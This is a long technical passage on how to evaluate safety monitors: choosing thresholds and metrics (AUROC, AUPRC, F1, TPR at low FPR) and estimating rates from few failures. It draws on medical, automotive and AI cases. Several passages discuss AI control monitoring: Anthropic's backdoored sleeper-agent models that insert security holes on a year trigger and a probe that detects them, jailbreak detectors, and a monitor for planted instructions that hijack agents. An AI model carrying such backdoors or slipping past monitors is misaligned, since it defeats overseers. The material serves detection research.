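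Those figures don't show that the false alarms caused the delay. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues come closer in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), which compares response times at different alarm rates. They recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

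Response times rose with the number of alarms, but much more for low-severity alarms than for high-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the response time for high-severity alarms, while only about five extra alarms an hour added one second for low-severity alarms. If a department went from 120 to 240 alarms an hour, staff would take about one second longer to respond to high-severity alarms and 25 seconds longer to respond to low-severity ones. This suggests that staff protect their response to the alarms they consider serious. The study counted both real and false alarms, and hours with more alarms may also have been busier in other ways.

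Ignoring alarms and answering them late affect the break-even precision differently. If an operator ignores half of all alarms at random, the benefits and the harms both halve, so the break-even precision stays the same. But the system now responds to only half of the failures the monitor detects, so a TPR of 95% becomes an effective 47.5%, and the high FPR has in effect produced more misses. If the operator answers every alarm but too late to help in half the real cases, $e$ falls to 0.5 while each false alarm does as much harm as before. The break-even precision then nearly doubles if it was already low.

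### Emergency braking suppressed to avoid false alarms

Engineers may respond to false alarms by suppressing the fallback itself. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described how the car's emergency braking worked.

When Uber's automated driving system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

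The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
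| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The delay took up one of the 1.2 seconds that remained after the system recognized the emergency.

The delay was only one of the causes. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected the emergency, it could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits. Its design also ruled out maximum braking when that would only make a collision less severe, so the system would not have braked hard even after the delay.

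Uber's design relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. The operator had spent 34% of the drive looking down toward the center console, where her phone was streaming a television show, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The car's factory-fitted collision avoidance was also off, because it was designed to deactivate during tests of Uber's system. After the crash, Uber changed its system to apply the maximum allowed braking even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

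## Choosing a threshold and a summary score

Every TPR, FPR and precision given so far is for a monitor with a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but also some real ones. Researchers use summary scores to compare monitors before choosing a threshold. Some of these scores can be excellent even for a monitor that is useless at any threshold that keeps false alarms to a number an operator can handle.

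### The ROC curve and the precision-recall curve

The monitor in the earlier example checks 100,000 decisions, 100 of which are failures, and has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 2%. Suppose its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe decisions and one for failures, with centers 2.9 standard deviations apart to match those two rates. Moving the threshold then gives these results.

| FPR | TPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
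|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 80% | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 72% | 72 | 999 | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 42 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A monitor that guesses at random follows the diagonal. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. For a known base rate, each point on one curve determines a point on the other. If failures became ten times as common, the precision-recall curve would rise but the ROC curve would not change.

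The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that the monitor gives a random failure a higher score than a random safe case. The area under the precision-recall curve is called the AUPRC. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, but an AUPRC equal to the base rate (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.98 and an AUPRC of about one third.

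### What AUROC and F1 hide

AUROC averages over all false positive rates, and half of that range lies above 50%, where no operator would run a monitor. It also barely changes when a monitor raises enough false alarms to overwhelm a reviewer. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that when there are many safe cases, a large number of false positives raises the false positive rate only slightly.

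Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1,000 of the 99,900 safe decisions score higher than every failure and the rest score lower than every failure. The AUROC is 0.99, but the monitor catches no failures at any FPR below 1%, and a reviewer working down from the highest score would see 1,000 false alarms before the first failure.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{real alarms}}{\text{all alarms} + \text{all failures}}$$

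F1 requires a threshold, and it depends on the base rate because the base rate affects the number of false alarms. In a 20-case example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.6 when ten cases are positive and 0.43 when five are. The effect is much larger at the base rates that monitors face. The figures below are for the monitor in the running example, with its threshold fixed.

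| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 2% | 98% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 29% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% | 0.07 |

A monitor with the same true positive rate and false positive rate in both settings can therefore have an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced test set and 0.07 in operation, so readers can learn very little from an F1 reported without its base rate.

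F1 is also a poor guide for choosing the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example monitor reaches its highest F1, 0.38, at a threshold where its FPR is about 0.04% and it catches only a third of the failures. That threshold is best only if a needless fallback does slightly more than a fifth as much harm as a failure. This ratio comes from the F1 formula rather than from a judgment about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 measures against two requirements and found that only F1 failed both. The first is that the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the second is that a measure should either leave out the harm done by errors or account for it properly.

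### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier, a standard reference for this view, argue that readers tend to mistake a low FPR for good performance, while precision shows directly what share of alarms will be real. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites them, repeats the argument, and says that AUROC can mislead because the abundant normal cases may dominate it.

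Two hypothetical monitors show why people like AUPRC. The first gives 60% of failures higher scores than any safe case, but its scores don't separate the remaining failures from safe cases. The second gives 60% of safe cases lower scores than any failure, but its scores don't separate the remaining safe cases from failures.

| | Recognizes 60% of failures | Recognizes 60% of safe cases |
|---|---|---|
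| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 60% | 0.25% |
| TPR at an FPR of 40% | 76% | 100% |
| AUPRC, base rate 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC, base rate 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.0025 |

AUROC can't distinguish the two monitors, but at the realistic base rate AUPRC is much higher for the one that most operators would want. However, if every failure had to be caught and false alarms did almost no harm, the other monitor would be better, and AUPRC would rank them in the wrong order.

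McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what AUPRC rewards. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form. Let $S$ be the score, and let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen failure. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(S > t)}\right]$$

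AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at the score of each failure in turn. AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of all cases that score above the threshold before averaging. Few cases score above a high threshold, so false alarms there count much more in AUPRC. At the strictest threshold in the first table, the monitor flags 31 of 100,000 decisions, so the division multiplies the FPR by about 3,200. At the loosest, it flags about 10,000, so the FPR is multiplied by only about 10.

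The base rate appears in the AUPRC formula as a factor that is the same for every monitor on a given test set. AUPRC and AUROC can therefore rank monitors differently only because they give different weight to high-scoring errors.

The second theorem follows from this. A mistake here is a safe case that scores just above a failure, with no other case between them. Swapping any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top of the ranking. Suppose ten cases include two failures, ranked second and tenth. Moving either failure up one place raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. AUPRC, computed as average precision (the mean of the precision at each failure), rises from 0.35 to 0.60 if the failure ranked second moves up, but only to 0.36 if the one ranked tenth does.

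McDermott and colleagues' third theorem is about subgroups. Suppose the cases fall into groups 0 and 1, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in group 0, so that a share $t$ of the cases with score $t$ are failures. Let $M$ be the set of mistakes, with mistake $i$ involving the neighboring cases $i$ and $i+1$, let $a_i$ be the group of case $i$, and let $f'_j$ be the model after somebody corrects mistake $j$. As the base rate $\pi_0$ of group 0 falls toward zero,

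$$\lim_{\pi_0 \to 0} P\left(a_i = a_{i+1} = 1 \;\middle|\; i = \arg\max_{j \in M} \text{AUPRC}(f'_j)\right) = 1$$

When failures are rare enough in one group, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two cases from the other group. In the earlier camera example, failures were eleven times as common in rain as in dry weather, yet 45 of the 100 failures happened in dry weather. Tuning that monitor for AUPRC could improve it mainly in rain.

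The strength of the effect in practice is less clear. The theorem describes a limit and assumes perfect calibration, which McDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. In their simulations, one group had a base rate of 5% and the other 1%. They repeatedly tried 15 slight shuffles of the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by AUPRC favored the group with more positives and lowered the other group's AUROC, while choosing by AUROC raised both groups' AUROC. But each group had only 100 cases, so the group with the 1% base rate had about one positive.

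On four real datasets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The tendency was stronger where the base rates differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.905, though this was calculated from only eight points.

McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

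Van Calster and colleagues go further in defending AUROC. They argue that it isn't misleading, since it measures only how well the scores separate the two classes and isn't meant to show how common false alarms will be. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, ignores true negatives, and mixes separation with usefulness without stating how to weigh missed failures against false alarms. They also accept that no AUROC value, however high, is enough to show that a model is useful.

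McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing monitors with no particular use in mind, because nobody knows yet which mistakes will matter. They also recommend it when misses do serious harm, since the threshold will be low and ranking errors among the highest scores won't change which failures the monitor misses. AUPRC suits the opposite case, where false alarms are the serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

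For many runtime monitors, each alarm stops a car or takes up a reviewer's time, so only the top of the ranking matters. AUPRC's weighting is then closer to what the operator needs than AUROC's equal weights. McDermott and colleagues proved that rarity is not itself a reason to choose AUPRC, but this reason still holds. A drug pump that only takes a second reading after an alarm needs the opposite weighting, even though its failures are equally rare.

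Someone about to deploy a monitor needs to know its TPR and FPR at the one threshold it will use, and doesn't need either area. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, notes that neither area reflects the workload from false alarms.

### Reporting the TPR at low false positive rates

A more direct summary is the TPR at a few fixed, low FPRs. One proposal for detectors of misaligned AI is to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% take up half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%, but only a hundredth of the width of a linear axis.

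A detector that Anthropic described in 2024 shows the difference this makes. The company's researchers had deliberately trained "sleeper agents", language models that write normal code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. To build the detector, they recorded a model's internal activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and subtracted one from the other. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

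The results are more mixed when measured by TPR at the three fixed points than by AUROC, which was around 99% and suggests little room for improvement. The last three columns assume 100,000 prompts, 100 of which would trigger the bad behavior.

| FPR | TPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 89 | 999 | 8.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 26 | 100 | 21% |

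The bell-curve monitor from the start of this section has a lower AUROC, 0.98, and is worse at the first two points. But at an FPR of 0.001, it catches 42% of failures, while this detector catches 26%. An operator who could tolerate only 100 false alarms would do better with the bell-curve monitor, despite its lower AUROC.

(The result may also flatter the method. Anthropic's researchers warn that training in the trigger may have made it unusually easy to detect, and the best of 1,000 random directions already had an AUROC of 95.3%.)

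The practice comes from research on privacy attacks. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

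Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that guesses a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of image records. But among the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. They therefore recommended reporting logarithmic ROC curves and the TPR at FPRs such as 0.1% or 0.001%, which they describe as normal in other areas of computer security. They preferred this to precision and recall because the share of members in a population is often unknown.

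Privacy researchers still work this way. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports the TPR at low FPRs as a main result and AUROC only as a supplement, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the logarithmic curve. Researchers are now starting to evaluate monitors this way too. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing AI agents, scores fault detection during a run by the TPR at an FPR of 5%. The entrants caught 6% to 12% of 82 faults planted in recorded runs, while a random reference caught 2%.

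Privacy attacks and safety monitors both need a low FPR, but for different reasons. A privacy attack that exposes one user in a thousand has succeeded, whereas a monitor that catches one failure in a thousand is close to worthless. Monitors need a low FPR because failures are rare, so false alarms would otherwise far outnumber real ones.

Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to requiring a fixed minimum rate, such as "at least 90% sensitivity". The threshold this implies changes with the base rate and the model, and nothing in decision theory supports such a requirement. This is a good argument against treating 5% or 0.1% as a target, but a weaker one against reporting the TPR at three points so that readers can look up the one nearest their needs.

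### Four ways to set a threshold

**From safe data.** The most common method uses only safe cases. The engineer collects a calibration set $C$ of them, decides on a tolerable false positive rate $\alpha$, and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of their scores:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{S(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Robotics researchers set their per-episode thresholds in the same way. The method needs no examples of failures, which is a great advantage when there are hardly any, but it therefore doesn't control the TPR. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that the calibration set needs at least 59 independent safe cases to give 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%.

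If reviewers can handle $B$ alarms a day and the monitor checks $N$ cases a day, the engineer can set the threshold so that a share $B/N$ of ordinary traffic exceeds it. Suppose the bell-curve monitor's 100,000 decisions are one day's traffic. With a budget of 50 alarms a day, the FPR is about 0.023%, the monitor catches 27 of the 100 failures, and 54% of its alarms are real. With 200 alarms a day, it catches 47 failures, which is less than twice as many for four times as many alarms to review.

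*VAE-Inf* uses a version of this rule to score detectors that have no threshold of their own. Fraud makes up 0.17% of its credit card data, so it flags the 0.17% of cases with the highest scores. The number of alarms then equals the number of frauds, which makes precision and recall equal. This is convenient for a benchmark, but an operator has no reason to want the number of alarms to match the number of failures.

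*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for attacks on language models, picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%. It justifies this limit by saying users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its FPR exceeds roughly 1%. But people respond to the number of alarms they get, and a 1% FPR produces one false alarm a day at 100 safe requests per day and 1,000 at 100,000. A limit on false alarms per day would fit that reason better.

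**Weighing false alarms against missed failures.** When the score is a trustworthy probability of failure, the break-even rule applies to each case separately, and the monitor should raise an alarm if the probability exceeds $h/(h+eH)$. Doctors set thresholds in this way. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (up to 1.5).

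The same weights give a score called net benefit. For a threshold $t$ and $n$ patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumors and 164 of 460 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. Operating on everyone would give 0.43 and operating on nobody would give 0, so at this threshold the model is only slightly better than operating on everyone, despite an AUROC of 0.91.

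Few monitor scores are trustworthy probabilities, and even ADNEX underestimated the risk in these patients. When Van Calster and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost, keeping the same nine-to-one weights, it was 6% instead of 10%. A search like this works for any score. In terms of the ROC curve, total harm is lowest where

$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{h}{eH}$$

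Loosening the threshold is a net benefit to the left of that point and a net harm to the right. For the bell-curve monitor, with a base rate of 0.1% and a fallback that always works, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Harm of a needless fallback, as a share of $H$ | Best FPR | TPR there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 81% |
| 0.05% | 11% | 95% |

Failures are equally rare in every row, yet the best FPR differs by a factor of more than 40.

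**From known failures.** The engineer can also collect examples of failures and choose the threshold that best separates them from safe cases. Dang and colleagues tested how well this works when the failures in operation differ in kind from those collected. Their setup resembled Guérin and colleagues' experiment. It used nine types of unusual input, which they call threats, and counted the network's errors as failures. For each threat, they set the threshold using four sets of images: familiar images alone, familiar images plus that threat, familiar images plus the other eight threats, and all of these together.

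Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by F1. In 116 of the 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every input, because failures were very common in some of the tuning sets. If 80% of cases are failures, rejecting everything gives perfect recall and 80% precision, for an F1 of 0.89. They then tried two remedies. One was to duplicate cases from the smaller class before computing F1. The other was to maximize the g-mean, $\sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

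Thresholds were best when the threat was known in advance. When it was not, tuning on familiar images alone did better on g-mean than tuning on familiar images plus the eight other threats, and equally well on F1. Adding the true threat to a tuning set that already included the other eight made no difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores out so much that the threshold fits none of them. Tuning on threats closer to the expected one might help, but the study did not test this.

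Using familiar images alone is not the same as the quantile method, because it still included the network's errors on those images. Dang and colleagues compared g-mean with the usual quantile threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers. G-mean had better recall and a better overall balance, but worse precision and more false alarms.

That last result is not a good reason to use g-mean when failures are rare, because g-mean gives the TPR and the true negative rate equal weight whatever the base rate. Maximizing it for the bell-curve monitor gives an FPR of about 7%, which means over 7,000 false alarms for 93 caught failures. That threshold is optimal only if a needless fallback does a thousandth as much harm as a failure.

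### Why the chosen rate may not hold in use

A threshold that gives an FPR of 5% on calibration data gives the same rate in operation only if safe cases there get similar scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The FPR of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR closer to 5%, but the detectors then missed most prompts from some kinds of attack, including some for which the AUROC was high.

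A very strict threshold can still cause many false alarms on new kinds of input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds for a text-similarity monitor so that none of 192 safe calibration replies from either of two models caused an alarm. On new request templates and source formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's safe replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of failures caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

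Gao evaluated a monitor that used a model's internal activations to predict whether planted instructions would hijack an AI agent. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for a 5% FPR, it caught none of 38 unsafe cases. Two related monitors had actual FPRs of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

Part of the explanation is that Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but set the threshold over groups of ten attempts at the same task, any of which could raise a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the number of camera frames, so the threshold had to be much higher. Gao also considers the test too small to be conclusive, because it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases planned.

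Reusing data can lead to a poor choice of threshold even when conditions don't change. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that rejects sounds too far from a set of reference coughs. The threshold with the best F1 on the validation data was 39.5, but its F1 fell from 82.0% there to 34.3% on the test data. The reference coughs came from the validation data, so validation coughs were closer to the center of the reference set, at 30.8 units on average, than test coughs, at 44.7. The threshold therefore rejected many real coughs in the test data.

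One remedy is to set the threshold using safe cases from the system's own operation and keep updating it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tried this with monitors for robots in simulation. A fixed threshold flagged between 8.2% and 23.2% of successful episodes, depending on the set of tasks. An updated threshold flagged between 8.2% and 8.9%, but this rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together and failures became frequent.

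The monitor's performance depended heavily on which episodes were used to update the threshold. On one set of tasks, when the threshold was recomputed from successful episodes alone, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing episodes and 8.2% of successful ones. When all episodes were used, the failures' high scores raised the threshold, and the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures and 0.5% of successes. Updating from successes requires knowing which episodes succeeded, which is easy to see when a robot has to stack blocks. But an AI agent's silent failure looks like a success, so its scores would be included in the update and make the next such failure harder to catch.

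## Estimating the rates from few failures

A monitor with a fixed threshold has a definite TPR and FPR, but a test can only estimate them. The TPR estimate uses only the failures in the test set, and the FPR estimate uses only the safe cases. If a test set of 100,000 cases contains 20 failures, the TPR estimate is based on just those 20 cases.

### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a monitor catches 16 of 20 failures, or 80%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true TPR, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

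$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of failures. Here it runs from 62% to 98%. If the monitor had caught all 20 failures, the square root would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, which is absurd after 20 cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated many small tests with high true rates. With fewer than 50 cases, Wald intervals often captured the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

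The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For $k$ catches among $n$ failures, it is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval for the true positive rate is centered on the rate the monitor would have with about two more catches and two more misses, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 failures, the interval runs from 58% to 92%.

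The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, comes directly from the probabilities of each result. Its lower limit is the TPR at which a monitor would catch 16 or more of 20 failures only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the TPR at which it would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This gives an interval of 56% to 94%. The method captures the true value at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are a little wide.

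| Failures caught | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

Wilson and Bayesian intervals are both reasonable choices. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either for small evaluations, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results.

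The running example has 100 failures and 99,900 safe decisions, which give an interval of 1.9% to 2.1% for the monitor's FPR and 71% to 87% for its TPR. The uncertainty in the TPR hardly affects precision, which stays between 3.4% and 4.2%. It matters much more for the remaining risk, because the monitor could be missing from 13% to 29% of failures.

Anglin also calculated that an evaluator needs about 245 failures to estimate a TPR of 80% to within 5 percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means labeling about 245,000 randomly chosen cases. Getting within 2.5 points takes 983 failures, four times as many.

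### When a test has no false alarms

If a monitor has a given FPR, the chance that it raises no false alarm on $n$ independent safe cases is $(1-\text{FPR})^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the largest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 safe cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. With one false alarm, the evaluator needs about 47,000 safe cases.

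A monitor that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true FPR is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 30,000 safe cases. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The rule applies to misses too. To show that its TPR is above 99%, a monitor must catch about 300 failures without a miss, and few test sets for rare failures contain that many.

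Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The same caution applies to monitors, since 3/n is an upper limit and may be high only because the test was small.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how much this limit can matter for precision. A company working for the vendor commissioned the study, which tested a commercial service that screens messages for scams, bullying and other harms. The English test set had about 118 harmful and 118 harmless messages for each of six categories of harm. In three categories, the service flagged no harmless messages.

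The estimated precision in those categories is 100% at any base rate. Tuzhykov calculated a cautious lower bound on precision from the lower Wilson limit of recall and the upper Wilson limit of the FPR. With no false alarms, the upper Wilson limit is about 3.8/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three, because it leaves 2.5% above the limit instead of 5%. The table shows three of the six categories.

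| Category | Recall (interval) | FPR (interval) | Precision at a 1% base rate: estimate | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling harm | 85.6% (78.1% to 90.8%) | 0% (0% to 3.2%) | 100% | 20.0% |
| Bullying | 89.1% (82.2% to 93.5%) | 1.7% (0.5% to 6.1%) | 35% | 11.9% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% (86.4% to 96.0%) | 4.3% (1.8% to 9.6%) | 18% | 8.3% |

Almost all of the gap for gambling harm comes from uncertainty in the FPR. Using the estimated recall instead of its lower limit would raise the bound only from 20% to 22%. Testing ten times as many harmless messages, still with no false alarms, would raise it to about 71%. An evaluator who wants to know a monitor's precision should therefore usually collect more safe cases next, which are also much easier to find.

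The safe cases also have to resemble real traffic. Tuzhykov's harmless messages were deliberately difficult, including genuine bank warnings and friendly bets, so the FPR may be lower on ordinary messages.

### Frames from one run are not independent cases

Neighboring frames in a robot's run look alike, so 30,000 frames from about 136 runs of 220 frames each may contain far less information than 30,000 separate situations would. If the monitor raises no false alarm in those frames, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the FPR per frame, but this bound may be too low because it assumes independent frames.

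Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of $B$ cases each, it is approximately

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(B-1)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if frames from the same run are no more alike than frames from different runs, and 1 if all frames in a run get the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect for 220-frame runs is 22.9, so the 30,000 frames are worth about 1,310 independent ones. The upper limit on the FPR is then roughly 0.23%, 23 times the naive figure.

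When the monitor raises no false alarms, every frame has the same result, so we can't estimate $\rho$ from the data. The safest approach is to count runs instead of frames. If there is no false alarm in 136 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 2.2% of runs would contain one.

Failures have the same problem. Suppose the 20 failures from the first example are frames from five runs, four from each, and the monitor catches every failure in four runs and none in the fifth. It has effectively caught four of five failures rather than 16 of 20, and the Wilson interval widens from 58%–92% to 38%–96%.

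With more runs, an evaluator can measure the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program draws runs at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the set contains. It then calculates the TPR or FPR from all the frames of the runs it drew. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

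Resampling whole groups of related trials can give much wider intervals than the Wilson method. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, used this kind of resampling and got intervals that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide when it pooled the models.

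When there are few runs, intervals made by resampling runs still miss the true value too often. Anglin simulated a text classifier tested on about 30 texts from each author. For a robot monitor, runs take the place of authors and frames take the place of texts. With fewer than 20 authors, cluster bootstrap intervals captured the true value less than 90% of the time. Two other methods captured it 94.7% of the time with 20 authors. The first adds one made-up author with one success and one failure, then resamples authors and the texts within each author. The second adjusts an interval similar to Wilson's for the effective sample size and the number of authors.

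### Ways to get more failures

Waiting for failures to happen can take years. Engineers have three main ways to get more of them, and each supports different rates.

| Method | What engineers do | Rates it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched test set | Add real failures from logs and incident reports to ordinary cases | TPR and FPR, but not the base rate or precision in use | The collected failures are as hard to detect as the others |
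| Fault injection | Add smoke, noise, missing frames or planted instructions to ordinary inputs | TPR for the injected faults | Real faults look the same to the monitor |
| Simulation | Run the system in a virtual world | TPR and FPR, and also the base rate if the simulated events have realistic frequencies | The simulated inputs, behavior and frequencies are realistic |

The assumption behind enriched test sets fails if engineers found the failures with the monitor they are testing. The monitor has a TPR of 100% by construction on incidents that engineers investigated only because it raised an alarm. Crash reports have a milder version of this problem, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

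Artificial failures may be easier to detect than real ones. Language models wrote all the messages in Tuzhykov's test, and nearly all came from Claude and Gemini. The service caught 93.6% of Claude's harmful messages and 89.5% of Gemini's, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) from Qwen, a third model included as a check. It missed Qwen's messages at five times the rate it missed Claude's. The Qwen sample is small, with an interval of 49% to 82%, and the models may write differently. But if real harmful messages are more like Qwen's, the main result is much too high.

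Artificial failures can also make a sample seem larger than it is. Adding 50 kinds of noise to 20 street scenes produces 1,000 images, but they still show only 20 scenes.

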